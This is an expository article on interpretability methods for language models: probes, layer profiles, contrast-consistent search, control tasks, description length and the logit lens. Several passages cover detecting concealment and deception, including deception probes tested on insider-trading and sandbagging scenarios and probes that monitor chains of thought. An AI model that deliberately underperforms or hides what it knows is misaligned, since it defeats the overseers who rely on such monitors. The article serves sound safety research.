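# Finding the layers and activations that encode knowledge, output consistency and concealment in large language models

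## What it means for a layer to encode something

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each item in its vocabulary comes next. The computation runs through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer produces vectors of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, examine activations to find out whether the model had a fact available that it failed to give, why it answers two wordings of one question differently, and whether it is holding something back. The finished answer alone does not settle these questions.

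Researchers must first choose which activations to examine, because a model produces far too many to examine them all. They often report this choice with a statement like "layer 15 encodes truth". Such a statement can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

### From tokens to a prediction

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". "The city of Paris is in France." would probably become eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which has hundreds of numbers in a small model and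 up to tens of thousands in a large one.

From there on, each token position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. The name and the picture come from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*: every layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out some rescaling steps, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also do, the stream after layer ℓ is

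h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where attention(ℓ) and MLP(ℓ) stand for the outputs of the two parts. So the vector at layer 20 is the original embedding plus forty additions.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector at every available position. A softmax function turns these products into weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to add a weighted mix of those positions' contents to the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, typically to about four times its width, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Barez and colleagues describe a rough split in which attention routes information and MLPs often recall facts.

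In the example, the stream at the fourth position starts out as only the embedding of "Paris". Attention adds information from "city of", which makes the French capital a more likely reading than a person called Paris, and MLPs can add associated facts, including the country. At "in", heads can copy the country from the "Paris" position. By the last layer, the vector at "in" has to favour "France", because the output layer works directly on that vector. It multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item to get a score (a logit) for each item, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

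In these models, an attention head takes input only from the current position and earlier ones, and an MLP takes input only from the current position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). The vectors at "Paris" are therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to "France" or to "Poland", so no layer at that position can encode whether the finished statement is true. A claim such as "layer 15 encodes truth" must also specify the token.

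Elhage and colleagues point out that because each layer adds its output to the stream, information stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. They saw hints that some components do this. Information that a researcher can read at layer 20 may have been added at layer 8 and last used at layer 12, or it may never have been used.

### Decodable, used, expressed

A piece of information is *decodable* from an activation if a probe can recover it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "true statement", from activations. The model *uses* the information if changing it in the activation changes the answer. The answer *expresses* the information if a reader can get it from the answer alone.

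A value can be decodable from a layer even when the model's answer does not express it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a recall task. The prompt assigns a value to one key ("KEY1 = [apple]"), followed by hundreds of filler tokens, another key with another value, more filler, and finally a request for the value of KEY1. With 256 filler tokens in each gap, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, often answered with the wrong word from the right list. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream, using only these failures, and it recovered the correct word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. They call the value "present but not used", which is fair if "used" means that the value determined the answer. The value may still have influenced the answer too weakly to determine it.

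Finding out whether a model uses the information in its activations requires changing those activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct prompted to judge factual statements wrongly. They took a probe for truth and split the model's activations into thousands of features, which are directions learned by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Across five reruns the difference between the shared and probe-only features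 was smaller, 10.5% against 5.9%. The features a probe relies on are therefore a poor guide to which features drive the answer, although those particular to the probe do have some effect.

The difference between what a probe can decode and what a model uses is clearer in a toy setting. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions it read did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points. However, further tests suggested that attention uses the geometry of depth to locate the opener, so the removal result shows little more than that the models did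 not need those directions in this test.

Activations can also affect a model's output when a probe can barely read the answer from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, the vectors over the objects carry only weak traces of the total, but swapping them can change the model's count. In the final layers, a probe can easily read the total from these vectors, but swapping them has no effect. A likely explanation is that attention collects information from each middle-layer vector and the total forms elsewhere. Choosing the layer with the best probe would therefore select a late layer, where these vectors no longer affect the count.

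### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for truth gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statements with 0.9 and 0.7 each outscore all three false ones, and the one with 0.4 outscores two. The probe ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is about 0.89. A tied pair would count as half.

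A probe that ranks cases at random scores 0.5. A score well below 0.5 is still informative, because it means the ranking is reversed. If the labels in the example were swapped, the score would be 0.11, but the probe would separate the cases just as well.

AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe above classifies four of the six statements correctly. Halving all its scores makes it classify every statement as false, which lowers its accuracy to three in six but leaves the AUROC at 0.89. AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing layers, whose probes may have quite different scales. Plotting AUROC against the layer number gives a layer profile, and much of the literature consists of such profiles and arguments about what their peaks mean. Tiwari and colleagues, for instance, worked at layer 20 because Long and colleagues had found a peak near layer 21 of the same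 model, and because a sparse autoencoder was already available for layer 20.

The same measure can score the model's own answers if we rank cases by how strongly the output favours the designated answer. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) used this to track decodability, expression and use side by side in Pythia, a family of older open models with published training snapshots. After 1,000 training steps, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size. The output of the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, started at 0.524, barely above chance, and passed 0.9 only at the last snapshot. Pushing the activation along the probe's direction had no effect distinguishable from that of a random push in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and snapshot.

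This is a single-author preprint, and Xun grants that shifting activations at one site along one direction is the weakest intervention of its kind, so the null results don't show that the models didn't use the information. Because the probe succeeds this well on a barely trained network, it is probably detecting something near the surface of the prompt. Still, the same model had a near-perfect probe score and near-random output at the same moment.

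### Knowledge, consistency and concealment

Researchers use these methods to study several properties of a model, including knowledge, output consistency and concealment, which are easy to confuse. Knowledge is information the model holds that some fair test can bring out. Output consistency is agreement among the model's answers to the same question across wordings, samples, languages or formats. Concealment is withholding or denying information that the model can be shown to have.

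With a question about the capital of Australia, the combinations look like this:

| What the model does | Knowledge | Consistency | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "Canberra" in every wording | yes | yes | no |
| Answers "Sydney" in every wording, and no test brings out "Canberra" | no | yes | no |
| Answers "Canberra" to a plain question and "Sydney" to a leading one | yes | no | no |
| Follows an instruction to deny knowing, and answers "Canberra" once the instruction is gone | yes | no | yes |
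| Names a different city each time, and no test brings out "Canberra" | no | no | no |

Real models sometimes output correct information only under some prompts. With 1,024 filler tokens in each gap, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 correct answers in 400 to 399 when Karim and colleagues repeated the right value close to the question. This repetition changes more than the wording, because it gives the model a fresh copy of the value. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) notes that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns France the highest probability of any country. The model continues the text with a strong association, which produces a falsehood under this wording.

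When a probe is trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, the wrong answers include cases of ignorance, sensitivity to wording and deliberate denial. A good AUROC doesn't show which of these the probe has detected. Sorting the cases by instruction isn't reliable either, since Gemma-2-9B-Instruct still answered correctly 40% of the time under the prompt that required wrong answers.

### How many places there are to look

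A site is the location of an activation, specified by a layer, a token position and a component, such as the residual stream, the output of the attention heads or the output of the MLP. For a transcript of 500 tokens, a model with 32 layers has 32 × 500 = 16,000 sites in the residual stream. Including the attention and MLP outputs brings the total to 48,000. If each layer has 32 heads, counting each head separately instead of their combined output raises the total to 544,000.

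Testing a site by intervention takes at least one run of the model, so testing every site would take at least 48,000 runs for one transcript. Probing takes fewer runs, since a single run yields all the activations, but testing so many sites produces false positives. If none of the 48,000 sites held the information, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 2,400 of them. Positions must also correspond across texts. The 217th tokens of two transcripts generally have nothing in common, so researchers define positions by role, such as the last token of the question or the full stop after a claim.

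A complete sweep is feasible on short prompts. Marks and Tegmark ran one on LLaMA-2-13B with statements of the form "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They used patching, which means replacing an activation in one run with its counterpart from another run and observing the effect on the answer. Three groups of sites affected the answer: one over the city's name, one over the end of the statement and its full stop, and one over the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". For their study of truth, they used layer 15 over the full stop. The exact layer made little difference within a broad middle range, but the choice of token mattered. Over the last word of the statement, the main axes of variation sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

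Information can also be readable at many sites but affect the output at only a few. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a small model that does part of its reasoning in six vector steps instead of words. On a two-step arithmetic problem, the intermediate result is decodable at all six. They corrupted an input that this result depends on, then restored clean activations one place at a time. Restoring the marker just before the six steps brought accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first step recovered around 80% and the second around 70% at some layers, while restoring the later steps recovered nothing.

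It makes sense for researchers to decide which property they are looking for, and what would count as a case of it, before training anything. They can then shortlist sites using layer profiles and what the task implies about where the information could be (nothing about a statement's truth can be encoded before the statement's last word). Next, they can intervene on the shortlisted sites, and on some others for comparison, to see which affect the answer. It is worth choosing activations to explain in words only after these steps, for example with a verbaliser, a language model that describes another model's activations. Barez and colleagues warn that verbalisers may simply reconstruct the prompt from the activation and infer a plausible explanation from that prompt, so a fluent description is no evidence that the site was worth describing.

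## Training a probe at each layer and choosing among layers

Producing a layer profile takes few steps, but several choices in those steps can move its peak or create one where the layers do not differ.

### From labelled texts to a score for each layer

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) follows a typical version of the procedure. It studies whether OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, encodes facts in its activations that it fails to give in its answers.

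Ye and colleagues first created labelled inputs by writing out each multiple-choice question twice, once with its correct answer (label 1) and once with an incorrect answer (label 0). They took the incorrect answer from the model's own mistakes where there were any. Because every question appears once with each label, a probe cannot predict the label from the question's topic, but it could still do so from differences between the answers, for instance if correct answers tend to be longer.

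The next step is to choose which token's activations to use. Ye and colleagues used the last token of the answer because no earlier token has access to the whole answer. Running the model once on each input gives the activations at that token for every layer.

The researcher now splits the data into a training part, a development part and a test part. A random split often makes the test too easy. If the training part contains "The city of Paris is in France" and the test part contains "Paris is a city in France", a probe can get the second sentence right because it has memorised something about Paris. It is safer to keep all statements about one entity in the same part, and to keep at least one sentence template out of training.

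The remaining steps are to fit one probe per layer on the training data, choose a layer using the development data, and run that layer's probe once on the test data. Ye and colleagues chose the layer with the highest AUROC on the development data.

A careful procedure can still produce a misleading number. Ye and colleagues report that the models encode rare facts with 84% separability but express them only 54% of the time. The 84% is the average probability that the probe gives to correct answers, and the 54% is how often the smallest model picks the correct answer from four options. A probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would also reach 84%. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not directly comparable and rely on rankings instead, but the test AUROC would have been a better basis for the claim.

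### The logistic probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For an activation h at a given layer, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability that the label is 1, w is a vector with one weight for each dimension of h, and b is a single number. In effect, the probe measures how far the activation lies along the direction w. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

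L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of example i and n is the number of examples. A true statement that gets a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one that gets 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The last term is the regularisation, which penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. It matters because activations have so many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, some direction almost always separates the examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Researchers usually rescale each dimension to mean zero and variance one before training, because otherwise the penalty falls more heavily on dimensions with small values.

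### Other kinds of probe

The simplest alternative is the difference of means. It sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, the average activation for label 1 minus the average for label 0, and has nothing to tune. It differs from logistic regression when dimensions share noise. Suppose truth shifts dimension 1, and the topic of a statement adds the same random amount to dimensions 1 and 2. The difference of means points along dimension 1, so it picks up the topic noise. A logistic probe gives dimension 2 a negative weight, which cancels the noise and makes the probe more accurate. This correction can reduce accuracy on new data where topics affect the two dimensions differently, so the difference of means may transfer better even when it scores worse on the original data.

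A small neural network can detect properties that no single direction captures. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared linear probes with small networks on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the large transformers. For tagging words with their part of speech (noun, verb and so on), a network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy and a linear probe 97.2%. For finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the network reached 92.3% and the simpler probe 89.0%. The extra capacity helped only on the harder task, and its drawback is that it also lets a probe memorise more.

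These probes read the activation at one token. When the relevant token isn't known in advance, a probe can pool over many tokens. An attention-pooled probe learns a second vector q, gives each token t the weight αₜ = softmax(q · hₜ), and applies a logistic probe to the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ. This sum is a plain average when q is zero, and nearly all the weight goes to one token when q is large.

Pooling over tokens can greatly improve a probe's performance. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven reasoning models to predict from the prompt and chain of thought whether the final response would be harmful. Probes that read only the last token had a mean AUROC of 0.720. Averaging over tokens raised it to 0.913, and taking the maximum of each dimension over tokens raised it to 0.925. The last-token probe did worse than both in all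 28 combinations of model and training data. Its output also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so much of its poor score may come from reading a noisy signal at an arbitrary point.

The same researchers avoided choosing a layer by training a probe at each of several layers and feeding the outputs into a further learned layer, which combines them into one prediction. This multi-layer probe matched or slightly beat the single-layer probes. It is attractive as a monitor that raises an alarm, but less useful for finding where in the network the information is. Pooling over tokens has the same drawback.

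### Probing without truth labels

All of these probes need labels, and researchers can only label statements whose truth they know themselves. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, does without them. It uses pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The two texts differ in their last word, and one of them is true while the other is false. To remove the difference that comes from the last word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a probe p of the logistic form to minimise, on average over the pairs,

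L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalizes the probe for inconsistency, when the probabilities of a statement and its negation don't add up to one. The probe could satisfy this term alone by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25. The final answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

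The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the better one. This selection inflates accuracy slightly, since coin flips on 400 test items would average about 52% by this method instead of 50%.

Across five models, CCS reached an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so labels help considerably. When prompts to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore seems to find what the model knows regardless of what it outputs, but most of the other models were not misled by these prompts, so their results don't test this.

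*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raises a serious objection to CCS. For any yes-or-no property of a question q, let f(q) be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p(x⁺) = f(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − f(q) makes both terms of the loss exactly zero. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor truth over any other feature that flips between the paired texts in this way.

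The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to chance, and many of its probes, which differed only in their random starting point, predicted the added word perfectly. Two much simpler methods, one based on the main axis of variation and the other on splitting the data into two clusters, also found the added word. CCS seems to pick out whatever feature is most prominent, with the consistency term doing little to steer it towards knowledge.

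A more realistic distractor had the same effect. When the prompt included a character named Alice's opinion of each review, the probes predicted her opinion. In another experiment, the prompt described only her general attitude, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts that attitude applied to.

These prompts are arguably contrived. The one with Alice's explicit opinion called her an expert with whom everyone agrees, and a model trained to follow instructions needed a much more emphatic version of her view before the effect was as clear. It is unclear how often ordinary data contain such a dominant distractor. But people use CCS when they have no labels, so they cannot directly tell when it has found the wrong feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages is meant to remove the most salient difference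 within the pairs, and that CCS then relies on knowledge being the next most salient. A layer profile made with CCS may therefore show where some feature is prominent without showing that it is the same feature at every layer.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Even with labels, a probe may not find what its designers intended. A flexible probe may learn the task from its training examples and use the activations only to identify each example. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. In the control version of part-of-speech tagging, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. Nothing the model learned corresponds to these tags, so a probe can do well only by identifying words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

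The two probes that were almost equally accurate differed widely in selectivity. The linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points, while the network scored 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed its accuracy on the real task. Dropout did not reliably raise selectivity.

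Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes on both of ELMo's context-sensitive layers and on an untrained network that used the same word embeddings:

| Activations from | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

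The probe on layer 1 is more accurate by 0.6 points, but the probe on layer 2 is more selective by 5.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read at layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings, and that the probe uses it to guess the tag. This is plausible, since most words are usually used as one part of speech. But the higher selectivity doesn't show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. Layer 1 could make both words and their parts of speech easy to read, and being able to read the words easily would lower the probe's selectivity.

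Some papers criticise the control tasks themselves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that the ideal solution to such a task is a pure memoriser, which guesses the most frequent tag for any new word. Real language tasks are different, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that gets the labels by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone.

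For a truth probe like the one in the Paris example, a control task that gives each city a random label is not useful if the test set contains only new cities. No probe can beat chance on that task, because labels memorised in training do not help with new cities. Splitting the data by entity has already prevented this kind of memorisation from raising the test score. A useful control must target something that the training and test data still share, such as a template or a position.

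*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control labels to check whether its probes rely only on position. The probes predict which activations from a chain of thought will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting where an activation comes from. One control gives all activations from the same position a single random label, which a probe can only predict from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any link between the labels and individual activations. The paper measures selectivity as the AUROC on the real labels minus the AUROC on the control labels. With the shuffled labels as the control, selectivity was positive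 for all 50 probes in the main analysis, with means of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so these probes were detecting more than position.

High selectivity seems to be weaker evidence that the activations encode the property than Barez and colleagues take it to be. Suppose most of the false statements in a dataset contain the word "not" and the true ones don't. A probe that detects "not" will do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will be highly selective without measuring truth.

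### How easily a probe can read a label

Two probes may reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of data or complexity. Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a better probe makes the message shorter. But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the bit count has to include the probe as well.

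In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block, of t₁ labels, goes without any help from a probe. Then both train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. With K possible labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one.

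For example, 1,000 true-or-false labels might be split into blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. Encoding the first block takes 100 bits. If the probes typically give the right label a probability of 0.8 in the second block, 0.9 in the third and 0.95 in the fourth, those blocks take about 32, 30 and 44 bits, for a total of about 207. At another layer, the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95. The total would then be about 321 bits, although the final probes are equally good.

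The variational version puts the cost of the probe into the formula directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E is the expectation over weights drawn from β. The KL term measures how far β is from α. The online version is easier to use because it only requires training ordinary probes on growing portions of the data. The two versions gave similar results in Voita and Titov's experiments.

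Description length was more reliable than accuracy on ELMo's embedding layer. Voita and Titov's network probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the control labels took 267 kilobits to send, compared with 163 for the real ones. When they varied the probe's settings, accuracy on this layer was higher for the control task in 8 cases out of 10, while description length was shorter for the real task in all 10.

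Description length ranks layer 1 above layer 2, the reverse of Hewitt and Liang's ranking by selectivity on the same model and data. The part-of-speech labels took 85 kilobits to encode with layer 1 and 103 with layer 2, or 96 and 115 with the online version. Accuracy could not show which layer was better, because the ranking changed with the random seed. Layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed and trailed by 97.38% to 97.48% with another. Description length is the more direct measure of where a label is easiest to read, while selectivity is more useful as a warning that a probe may be memorising.

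A related measure is V-usable information, where V is the set of probes the researcher allows, such as all linear ones. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced it and uses encrypted messages as an example. Intercepted messages contain a great deal of information, in the classical sense, about an opponent's plans, but a reader without the key can't use it. Decrypting the messages makes that information usable without adding to it. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in general, which create no new information but can make existing information easier to learn from. Layers can also make existing information easier to use. Everything a model computes from a prompt is already implicit in the prompt, but a linear probe may only be able to read it from layer 15 onwards.

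For an activation R and a label Y, the definition is

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y | R) is the average of −log₂ p for the right label under the best probe in V, and H_V(Y) is the same average for the best probe that gets no activation. With balanced true-or-false labels, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If a probe typically gives the right label a probability of 0.6, the usable information is about 0.26 bits, and at 0.9 it is about 0.85 bits. Both probes could be 100% accurate, so accuracy alone would not distinguish their layers.

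Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, chose this measure for LLaMA 2 for that reason. They gave the model a text that supported either the true answer to a question or a false one, then trained linear probes on the question's tokens to tell which kind of text came before. At the last token of the question, the usable information rose through the layers, most steeply in the early ones. The layers where it appeared also depended on the token. In "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?", it appeared at lower layers for "Mike" and "occupation" but only at higher layers for "What". Each dataset had only about 200 texts per fact, with a fifth of them used for testing, so accuracy could only change in steps of 2.5 points.

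Unlike description length, V-usable information doesn't account for how much data the probe needed. It also assumes that the training and held-out data come from the same distribution, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. A high value at some layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on a new topic.

### Baselines for the text and the architecture

None of these measures would reveal that a probe is detecting the word "not" rather than truth. To check for this, researchers need a text-only baseline, such as a simple classifier trained on word counts with the same labels and split. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has computed anything about truth.

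Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared their probes with other language models that read the chain of thought and predicted whether the response would be harmful. On Qwen3-32B, the best of these judges reached an AUROC of 0.878, while the max-pooled probe trained on the model's own outputs reached 0.958. On Gemma-4-31B, the best judge reached 0.791, while a last-token probe also trained on the model's own outputs reached only 0.712. Without the judges for comparison, 0.712 might have looked like a modest success. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples and the judges, as far as the paper describes them, were not.

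An untrained-model baseline shows how much a probe can get from the architecture alone. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. A probe tagged parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy on the random network, compared with 97.8% on layer 1 of the trained one. Random layers still combine information from neighbouring words, and the embeddings already contain a lot. The difference was clearer in description length, which was 273 kilobits for the random network and 209 for the trained one.

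### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Suppose a model has 32 layers and the probe at each layer has a true accuracy of 0.80. With 200 test items, the standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 0.028. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer would appear to have an accuracy of about 0.80 + 2.07 × 0.028 = 0.86. Trying five token positions at each layer would raise this to nearly 0.88.

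Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream. Probes at neighbouring layers therefore tend to fail on the same items. If the errors at any two layers had a correlation of 0.9, the best layer would appear to score about 0.82. Using 2,000 independent items instead of 200 would have a similar effect.

Testing the chosen layer on data not used for training or selection removes the bias from its score, which would average 0.80. But each layer in this example is equally likely to score highest, so a paper could still report an unbiased 0.80 for a "truth layer" that was selected by chance.

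Comparing layers item by item is useful because their probes are all tested on the same items. If two probes disagree on 10 of 200 items, and one is right on 7 of these and the other on 3, the first is 2 percentage points more accurate. But 10 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

### Rules for choosing a layer

Choosing the layer with the best development score, as Ye and colleagues did, is reasonable when the goal is a good classifier for more data of the same kind. If several layers are nearly tied, chance decides which one scores best, but any of them will do for that purpose.

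Another rule, which requires no probe training, picks the layer with the largest ratio of variance between the two classes to variance within them. This is quick and has no settings to tune, but it can miss a signal that occupies few dimensions. For example, if 4,096 dimensions each have a variance of 1 within the classes, and the label shifts one dimension by 6 standard deviations, a probe could separate the classes almost perfectly. But the total variance would be 9 between the classes and 4,096 within them, a ratio of about 0.002, so the rule could easily pick a layer where the classes differ more in total but are much harder to separate.

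Choosing a layer by transfer makes more sense if the probe must work on topics or tasks it was not trained on. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because earlier work had found the best transfer there. They trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of an insider-trading scenario, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Probes trained on each of the other datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95 at the same layer.

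Layer 15 therefore contained the information, but the probe trained on role-playing had learned a direction that didn't transfer. Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 of the main axes of variation, and found that a probe trained only on role-playing could score 0.929 on the insider-trading dataset, up from 0.706. They picked these axes using labelled examples from the target datasets, so 0.929 is an upper limit that a monitor without such examples might not reach. Still, the result shows that poor transfer at a layer is weak evidence against that layer, since a direction that transfers may exist there and the training data may not have been varied enough to single it out.

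A probe can also perform worse than chance on a new dataset. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a probe for Gemma-4-12B on one collection of harmful and harmless material and tested it on another. Its AUROC was 0.307, so it tended to rank the harmless cases above the harmful ones. A researcher who chooses a layer by transfer performance should hold out a further dataset for the final test, because the dataset used to choose the layer has become development data.

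When the goal is to find where in the network something happens, reporting a band of layers is usually more honest than reporting a single layer. The researcher can report every layer whose development score is not reliably below the best, then test a few layers from across the band further. Each layer needs its own probe because the direction that separates true from false statements can change with depth.

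Sometimes the band covers nearly the whole network. Such a flat profile shows that the label is readable, but doesn't narrow down which layers matter. One possible reason is that the label can be read from surface features of the prompt, so the score is high from the first layer on. Another is that the residual stream carried the information from an early layer to the later ones. The scores may also be so close to perfect that they hide differences in how easily the probes learned the label, in which case description length or V-usable information may still separate the layers. Or the probe may have learned a second label that always agrees with the intended one in the training data.

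Even an untrained network can have a flat profile across layers. In Voita and Titov's random network, the two layers had the same part-of-speech accuracy, 95.7%, and the same description length, although neither had learned anything. In a trained model, probing the separate outputs of the attention heads and the MLP at each layer can help narrow the choice of layers, because these outputs show what a layer adds rather than what it inherits from earlier layers. Determining which layers affect the model's answer requires an intervention.

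## Reading intermediate layers through the model's own vocabulary

Researchers need a new set of labelled examples for almost every property they want a probe to detect. But every language model has an output layer that turns activations into words, and researchers can apply this layer to intermediate activations without labelling anything.

### The logit lens

This technique, the logit lens, dates from 2020. To use it on a question, a researcher takes the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the answer is about to begin, and treats layer ℓ as if it were the last layer. That means normalising the vector as the model does before its output layer, then applying the output matrix W_U and the softmax as usual:

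logit lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(ℓ)))

Doing this at each layer gives a series of predictions that ends with the model's actual one.

The last layer's stream is h(ℓ) plus everything the layers after ℓ add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens sets those additions to zero. It therefore assumes that they are small on average, and that a direction that favours "Paris" at the last layer also stands for "Paris" at layer ℓ. The second assumption is plausible because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

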